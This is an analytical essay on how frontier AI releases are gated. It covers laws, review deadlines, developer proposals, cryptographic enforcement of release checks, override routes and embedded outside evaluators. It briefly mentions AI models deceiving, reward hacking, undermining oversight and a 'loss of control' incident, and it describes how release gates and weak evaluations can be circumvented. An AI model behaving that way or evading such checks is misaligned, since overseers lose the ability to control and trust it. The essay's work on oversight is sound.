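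The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think it could gain attention and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen at once. With more money but less independence, the center might find more flaws in models but stop fewer releases.

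### Documents due by launch day

The main AI laws ask for documents around the time of launch. None of them makes the developer wait after handing the document over.

| Rule | What the developer owes | When | Does the launch have to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A Model Report on risks and safeguards, sent to the EU's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible extension | No |
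| California's SB 53 | A public transparency report | Before or at the same time as deployment | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar public report | From 2027, before or at the same time as deployment | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, since access is voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No |

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Under the act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. The authorities may therefore learn of a model well before its launch. Signatories must submit the Model Report by the time they put the model on the market. They can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report.

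With that extension, officials may receive the full analysis three weeks after the public receives the model, so the Code does not impose a waiting period.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, applies to new frontier models and to substantially modified versions of existing ones. The largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how involved outside evaluators were. The law lets a company launch a model on the day it reports this information, even if it truthfully reports that its outside tester had only three days or reached no verdict.

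An update like the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 might therefore need a new report or none at all, depending on how California interprets "substantial modification." In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way the state carries out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian approach. It fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes in its comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026. The most demanding state bills failed, and the ones that became law mostly mirror what the industry already does. Large developers already published a system card on launch day, so a law requiring something similar was easy for them to accept.

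Such laws still affect the order of checks a little, because a company that has to publish a risk summary by launch day must have done some kind of assessment by then, and it can face penalties for false claims. But the laws don't require that testers have enough time to find problems.

The voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 doesn't fill the gap. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Neither date depends on when a model is launched.

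### When the time runs out

The designers of a compulsory review must decide what happens if the authority hasn't answered by the deadline. Under *default approval*, the applicant may go ahead unless the authority objects in time, while a *licence* requires the applicant to wait until the authority approves.

American law uses default approval for new-drug trials. A company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug on people and may generally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application. The FDA can stop the trial by imposing a clinical hold, which lasts until the agency is satisfied.

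Large mergers work similarly. The companies notify the two federal antitrust authorities and may generally complete the deal after 30 days. If either authority makes a "second request" for information, the companies normally must wait another 30 days after supplying it. An authority that still objects must then go to court.

The company can't sell the drug until the FDA explicitly approves it. The FDA therefore uses default approval when a small number of monitored volunteers will take a drug, and requires a licence when millions of people might.

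The rules differ most when the reviewer is overloaded. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026. Five developers releasing at that pace would produce about 37 models a year. If each review took 30 days, an agency would be reviewing about three models at any time.

If it had enough staff for only two reviews at a time, or about 24 a year, 13 models a year would reach the public without a completed review under default approval. Under a licence, none would, but the backlog would grow by 13 models a year. A developer that submitted a model after the first year would wait about six months for its review to start.

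An agency could spend a full month on the models most likely to be dangerous and clear minor variants in a few days, rather than reviewing models by arrival date. This would help under either rule. For cyber risks, it could sort models using the order's classified threshold.

Default approval also puts pressure on officials to decide. If they are unsure on day 29, they have to judge whether the evidence justifies an objection. Under a licensing system, they can delay a model by not deciding, and they have a reason to do so because they are more likely to be blamed for a disaster they allowed than for a useful model they delayed.

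But default approval can reward a developer for being slow. A company that takes three weeks to answer the reviewers' questions has used up most of a 30-day review. The merger rule deals with this by making the companies wait until they have supplied the information. A review of AI models would need the same rule, and the review period should also restart if the developer changes the model substantially.

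### The proposals compared

Several people have proposed going further than the executive order. In an essay published on 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. He wanted the new body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

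In the first phase, developers would submit models voluntarily. Axios and the Council on Foreign Relations say they would do so up to 30 days before release, while Fortune (2026) says at least 30. The difference is important because "up to" guarantees testers no minimum time. The Council on Foreign Relations also says the tests would cover dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.

In the second phase of Hassabis's proposal, once the assessment had proved effective, models would be "required to pass it to be deployed in the US market", as SiliconANGLE quotes him. A model that hadn't passed by day 30 would presumably have to stay off the market.

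Under Third Way's proposal, which Sexton set out in August, review would be compulsory from the start. Reviewers would decide whether a model is safe to release, and one that failed could not go to the public. The proposal doesn't set a number of days, but decisions would have time limits and be reversible where possible, so a refusal would have to come up for review.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft and calls for compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release.

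The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay offers lawmakers several options for letting an agency act after a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the fault, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. This is milder than the licence suggested by the comparison with aircraft, whose makers need a certificate before they can sell a new design. A developer wouldn't need approval before each launch, so the framework is closer to default approval without a fixed review period.

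The framework treats an evaluation as a violation if the independent evaluator lacked "sufficient time and/or access". It doesn't define sufficient time, but 20 business days would be an obvious starting point for a new kind of model. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have had to explain why three working days were enough for the UK institute's tests of Opus 4.6, if it had relied on those tests to meet the requirement.

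OpenAI published its own proposal eight days earlier. The evaluator in that proposal can't block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closest to the drug-trial rule. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access before first releasing a covered model and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

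| Proposal | Time for review | If reviewers find a serious danger | If they haven't finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, first phase | About 30 days, voluntary | The developer decides | The developer may release |
| Hassabis, second phase | Not settled | The model can't enter the US market | The model presumably waits |
| Third Way | No number given | The model can't go to the public | The model presumably waits |
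| Anthropic's framework | "Sufficient time" | An agency can seek fines or a ban | The developer may release, but risks a violation |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release |

### Delay, politics and capacity

Delay is a stronger objection to review than it used to be, because developers now release models more often. In 2023, the median gap between a leading developer's releases was about 170 days, and a 30-day review would have taken up 18% of it. In 2026, the same review would take up 61% of the gap. A 60-day review would be longer than the gap, so a developer could have its next model ready before it could sell the previous one. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, concedes that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act.

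A delay can also keep useful tools from defenders. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the help of Claude Mythos, R&D World reports. Sexton would reduce this harm by giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access. That is sensible if the reviewers have already checked for dangers a small group could cause or suffer, such as an agent that breaks into other systems.

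Amodei also acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. Testing by specialists helps establish facts about the model, but officials still have to judge how much cyber risk is worth accepting in return for better medical research.

The June directive against Fable 5 is a recent example of the political interference that people fear. Sexton asks whether the administration would have issued a similar order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after a similar warning. He concludes that refusing to create a formal review doesn't keep the White House out of release decisions, because it already makes them case by case.

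He is right about that, but a licence could still make interference easier. An administration that disliked a company could stop its models by never finishing the review, and the company would have no decision to challenge. Under default approval, officials have to object by a deadline and give a reason a court can examine. Anthropic suggests further protections, such as making the agency sue before it can impose a remedy and requiring it to treat models with equal capabilities alike. If the danger were imminent, the agency could restrict a model before suing, but the restriction would lapse if a court didn't uphold it.

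Private reviewers might be harder for politicians to pressure. Sexton discusses the licensed "independent verification organizations" in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. If such an organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. But developers would pay the organisations that judge them, and a political appointee would still make the final decision. Sexton also notes that the bill does not require anyone to decide before launch whether the model should be released.

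Limited capacity is the objection that more money could most easily solve. Sexton puts the US center's budget at $15 million, above the Associated Press figure of $10 million, and wants at least $100 million. Divided among the 37 models in the earlier example, $10 million would provide about $270,000 for each, and $100 million would provide $2.7 million. Until funding increases, a licence requirement would create long queues, and default approval would let unexamined models through.

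Lawmakers could copy the FDA and use default approval for limited releases to vetted partners, where the developer can withdraw the model, but require a licence for releases that reach everyone. The case for a licence is strongest for frontier models with downloadable weights, because an objection after the 30-day deadline couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. If the authority missed the deadline for a hosted model, it could still order the developer to restrict it.

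## What makes the order binding

Until Congress passes one of these proposals, a developer's gating order is binding only if the developer enforces it on its own staff. A written policy relies on people remembering it and on someone being willing to stop a launch. Software can do part of the enforcement by blocking deployment until every check has a valid result.

### One release, step by step

The release below is invented, but each mechanism exists in tools that software companies already use. Suppose a developer finishes a release candidate on day 0. The candidate needs the three checks from the earlier example, which run at the same time and take 1, 10 and 3 days, then a sign-off and a seven-day wait.

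The developer starts by fingerprinting the candidate with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a model-signing tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the files are unchanged. The folder should also hold the misuse classifier and the system message, because changing either affects what users get.

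The testers then sign their results. In-toto, an open-source framework for securing software production, uses a *layout*, a signed file that lists the steps and the people or machines allowed to carry out each one. Whoever completes a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. In-toto also has a standard format for test results, which ties a pass, a warning or a failure to a particular hash. At the end, a program compares the records with the layout. If the red team tested an older snapshot than the one being released, the hashes don't match and the release stops.

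GitHub, a service that companies use to store code and run release scripts, can prevent approvers from signing off on a deployment until its tests pass. According to its documentation, a developer can make the deployment job depend on the test jobs. If a test fails, GitHub skips the deployment by default. It requests approval only after all the tests pass. GitHub's rule for ordinary code changes is looser. It blocks the change until the tests pass but lets a reviewer approve it while the tests are still running.

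In the deployment setting, a developer can list up to six people or teams as approvers, but only one of them has to approve. Anthropic, where the chief executive and the safety officer both decide, would therefore need two approval stages in a row, or an in-toto layout with a separate step for each of them.

If an engineer retrains the model on day 8 to fix a fault, the fingerprint changes and none of the earlier results count. GitHub has an optional setting that dismisses approvals when somebody changes code under review. GitHub blocks files larger than 100 megabytes, which rules out a frontier model's weights, but the developer can store the fingerprint there instead. With the setting on, updating the fingerprint cancels the old approvals.

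GitHub's wait timer can hold the deployment for up to 43,200 minutes (30 days). The developer in the example would set it to 10,080 minutes (7 days). The developer would need a different tool for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require.

| Event | Without the repair | With a repair on day 8 | With a repair that repeats only the short checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results valid | Day 10 | Day 18 | Day 11 |
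| End of the seven-day wait | Day 17 | Day 25 | Day 18 |

The repair delays the release by eight days, which gives the developer a strong reason to call the change too small to retest. The last column shows a compromise for minor changes, such as a new system message. The layout could accept the long check's result for the old version and require only the 1-day and 3-day checks again. The developer would have to define "minor" before anyone needed the exception.

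Finally, the computers that serve the model must check the fingerprint and the records before loading it. Otherwise, anyone with a copy of the weights and access to a server could skip the procedure. If a partner runs the model on its own servers, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India, those servers must make the same checks.

### What a signature can't prove

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key vouched for a result on a particular file, and that nobody has altered the record since. It doesn't show that the test could have found a problem. A test with one easy question produces a record just as valid as one from a month of red-teaming. A layout also can't enforce a check that nobody thought to include, such as the sycophancy test that was missing for GPT-4o.

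In the earlier formula, software can raise *q*, the chance that a finding stops the release, but not *d*, the chance that the tests find the flaw. If a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, tests that find 30% of such flaws leave a 3.5% chance of releasing one, even if every finding stops the release. Tests that find 80% leave a 2% chance, even if developers ignore a quarter of the findings. A company that automates weak tests may therefore have a better compliance record but release a riskier model than a company that runs good tests and sometimes ignores the findings.

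Strict matching also causes problems for slow tests. The human trials for Mythos Preview used an earlier snapshot, so the software would have rejected their results. Anthropic could have repeated the trials, or a named person could have signed a statement explaining why the older results still applied. I expect most developers would choose the statement, which at least records who made that judgment.

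People still have to judge the tests themselves. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site at OpenAI. They will review how well the company's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). The two organisations also hope to spend about eight weeks on a second assessment in early 2027. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the second assessment would include information on how results affect release decisions.

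### Who may skip a gate

By default, administrators on GitHub can bypass the rules that protect a deployment. A company can turn this off, but somebody can turn it back on. Every software lock eventually depends on a person, so the developer has to decide who that person is and who finds out when they override it.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company's leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. It also allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and assess whether it adds meaningfully to the overall risk. OpenAI has no similar duty to tell the public when its leadership overrules the safety group in an ordinary release.

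Anthropic's two approvers usually don't need the board's consent to proceed. The company publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions, so outsiders can read the argument for going ahead, but they may not learn if a specialist disagreed with it.

California's SB 53 adds some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a weak deterrent if delaying a launch costs many times as much, as in the earlier example. The law doesn't require a developer to announce each exception its framework allows.

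A developer still needs an emergency route for cases like the corrected model described earlier, but it is difficult to keep that route for emergencies only. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital where staff could open patient records outside their normal permissions by giving a reason. It found that staff did this too often for it to count as an exception. The logs were so large, and many of the reasons so uninformative, that auditing them for misuse was infeasible.

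A log alone is therefore poor protection. A developer could limit an emergency approval in several ways:

- define the emergency in advance, and exclude launch dates and competitors' releases
- require two people to agree, including one with no responsibility for the launch
- restrict the model to the use that the emergency requires
- end the approval after a few days unless somebody who didn't grant it renews it
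- finish the missing checks afterwards and publish how often the company used the route.

Publishing the number of emergency approvals would probably do the most to keep them rare. A developer that releases a frontier model every 49 days makes about seven releases a year. Two emergency approvals that year would mean that more than a quarter of its releases had skipped a gate, and outsiders would have good reason to ask why.

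### Evaluations that finished late

Anthropic gave a rare example of voluntary disclosure in October 2024, when it announced a new version of its safety policy. It reported that, in its first year under the old version, it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to its provisional tests. It also said that in some evaluations it might have got slightly better performance from the model by using standard techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or picking the best of several attempts.

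Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It said it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, and that the models were still far enough from the danger thresholds. This is plausible, since three days matter little when a model is well below a threshold. The weak techniques are more worrying than the delay, because they can make a model look less capable than it is. Software also could not have detected that the testers could have tried harder, though a timer would have caught the late tests.

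The old policy required evaluations at least every three months, to catch improvements in how people use a model, and the new policy extended the limit to six months. A longer interval can be better if it gives testers time to do better work, but the change also shows that a company can respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

### When the developer changes the rules

The 2024 policy kept the promise central to Anthropic's approach. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post from that October, quotes the company's "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The February 2026 policy dropped the pledge to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals continued.

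That argument may be right, but the original pledge was valuable because it was meant to hold even when stopping would hurt the developer. If a developer can withdraw such a pledge as competition increases, outsiders can't rely on it in the situation it was written for.

The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Mythos Preview entered internal use. Anthropic published a Risk Report around then. Under the new policy, a Risk Report covers an internally deployed model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Members of an online forum later noticed the shared date and asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview, and whether using the model internally would have broken the previous policy.

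One member saw reason to doubt that Anthropic had chosen the date to keep the model out of the report, since the company could have done that more clearly by starting internal use a day later. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered either question publicly.

The first question depends on what Anthropic had determined by 24 February, and the company has since admitted that it didn't know how risky the early versions were. Answering the second would require showing that the model had crossed a threshold in the old policy without the safeguards the policy required. The shared date doesn't establish that, and it isn't reliable evidence of motive.

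The current policy's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model has a similar weakness. Anthropic decides when the 30 days begin, because they run from its own determination that the model is riskier. The system card for Mythos Preview appeared 42 days after internal use began, but it would have met this deadline if Anthropic had made that determination on or after 8 March.

Developers could make their rules harder to loosen by applying a weaker version only to models whose training starts after that version is published. Stricter rules could apply immediately. In the software example, the developer could give its board or an outside body the key that signs the layout, so executives couldn't remove a check on their own.

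SB 53 is less demanding. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so the public may learn of the change after a launch. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. A promise that appears only in the company's own policy may therefore be much harder for the state to enforce.

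Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi). Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that his proposed law would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. A company couldn't rewrite that requirement before a difficult launch, though it could lobby Congress to change it.

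### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone outside the company also needs to be able to check whether it follows its rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". Their job would include reporting incidents and verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

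Embedded evaluators can check things that a tester with only the finished model can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final snapshot couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere a model runs. An evaluator with access to release records could see whether a sign-off came before the test it was supposed to depend on.

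Both companies had started by December, on very different terms.

| Evaluator and company | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
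| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models undermine oversight | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week review of alignment evaluations | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
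| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the stronger one. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

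At OpenAI, the assessors' access falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

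The four projects' narrow scope is a bigger problem for the order of checks before release than the missing messages. As thezvi points out, none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors might find a serious fault in a model and still not know whether executives had approved the model before the tests were complete.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) secures the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That should make a narrow assessment harder to mistake for a general endorsement.

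#### What outside reviewers have found

METR reviewed Anthropic's documents before it had people inside the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. A reviewer who relies on documents from the company still has to assume the company's answers are honest and complete.

A year later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and thought it plausible that these models had already crossed it.

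A signature is no check on this kind of judgement, and an outsider with good access was able to question it. But the review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed and two months after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. It could inform later decisions, but it was too late to delay or stop that release.

Readers also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said this project was separate from the embedded evaluators,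 so it doesn't show how well the new arrangement works.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, which makes the current arrangement sound stronger than it is. Bank supervisors work for an authority with legal powers, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can decide how much to show them. Anthropic does require that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. But METR can't stop a release, so its influence depends on whether executives, customers or officials act on what it publishes.

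### Auditors, courts and whistleblowers

The White House accord sets a deadline of 31 December for hiring external auditors, so at the start of the month the audits were still mostly a promise. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. But an assessment of one training run is much narrower than an audit of whether the company's controls work. An auditor could compare the dates of test results, approvals and launches for a sample of past releases. This would be an inexpensive way to find steps done out of order, and it wouldn't require publishing secrets about how the models work.

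California's SB 53 doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. The state can get information in other ways, including lawsuits. In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it wouldn't show an invited evaluator, but lawsuits usually begin after something has gone wrong.

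Employees often know early on that a check was skipped. Former OpenAI staff supplied most of the public evidence about the company's rushed and missing reviews. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't list embedded evaluators among those recipients, so an employee who reports a missing approval to an evaluator may have less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general.

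OpenAI's recent firing of three safety researchers could discourage other staff from speaking to assessors, thezvi argues, whether or not the dismissals were justified. The three had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face investigation and were fired ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three researchers regard OpenAI's programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

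Apollo's terms could add to that reluctance. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request formal statements about things they learn informally. This may work for technical questions, but an employee who wants to report that a manager skipped a gate is unlikely to want the company involved. METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would be a better rule.
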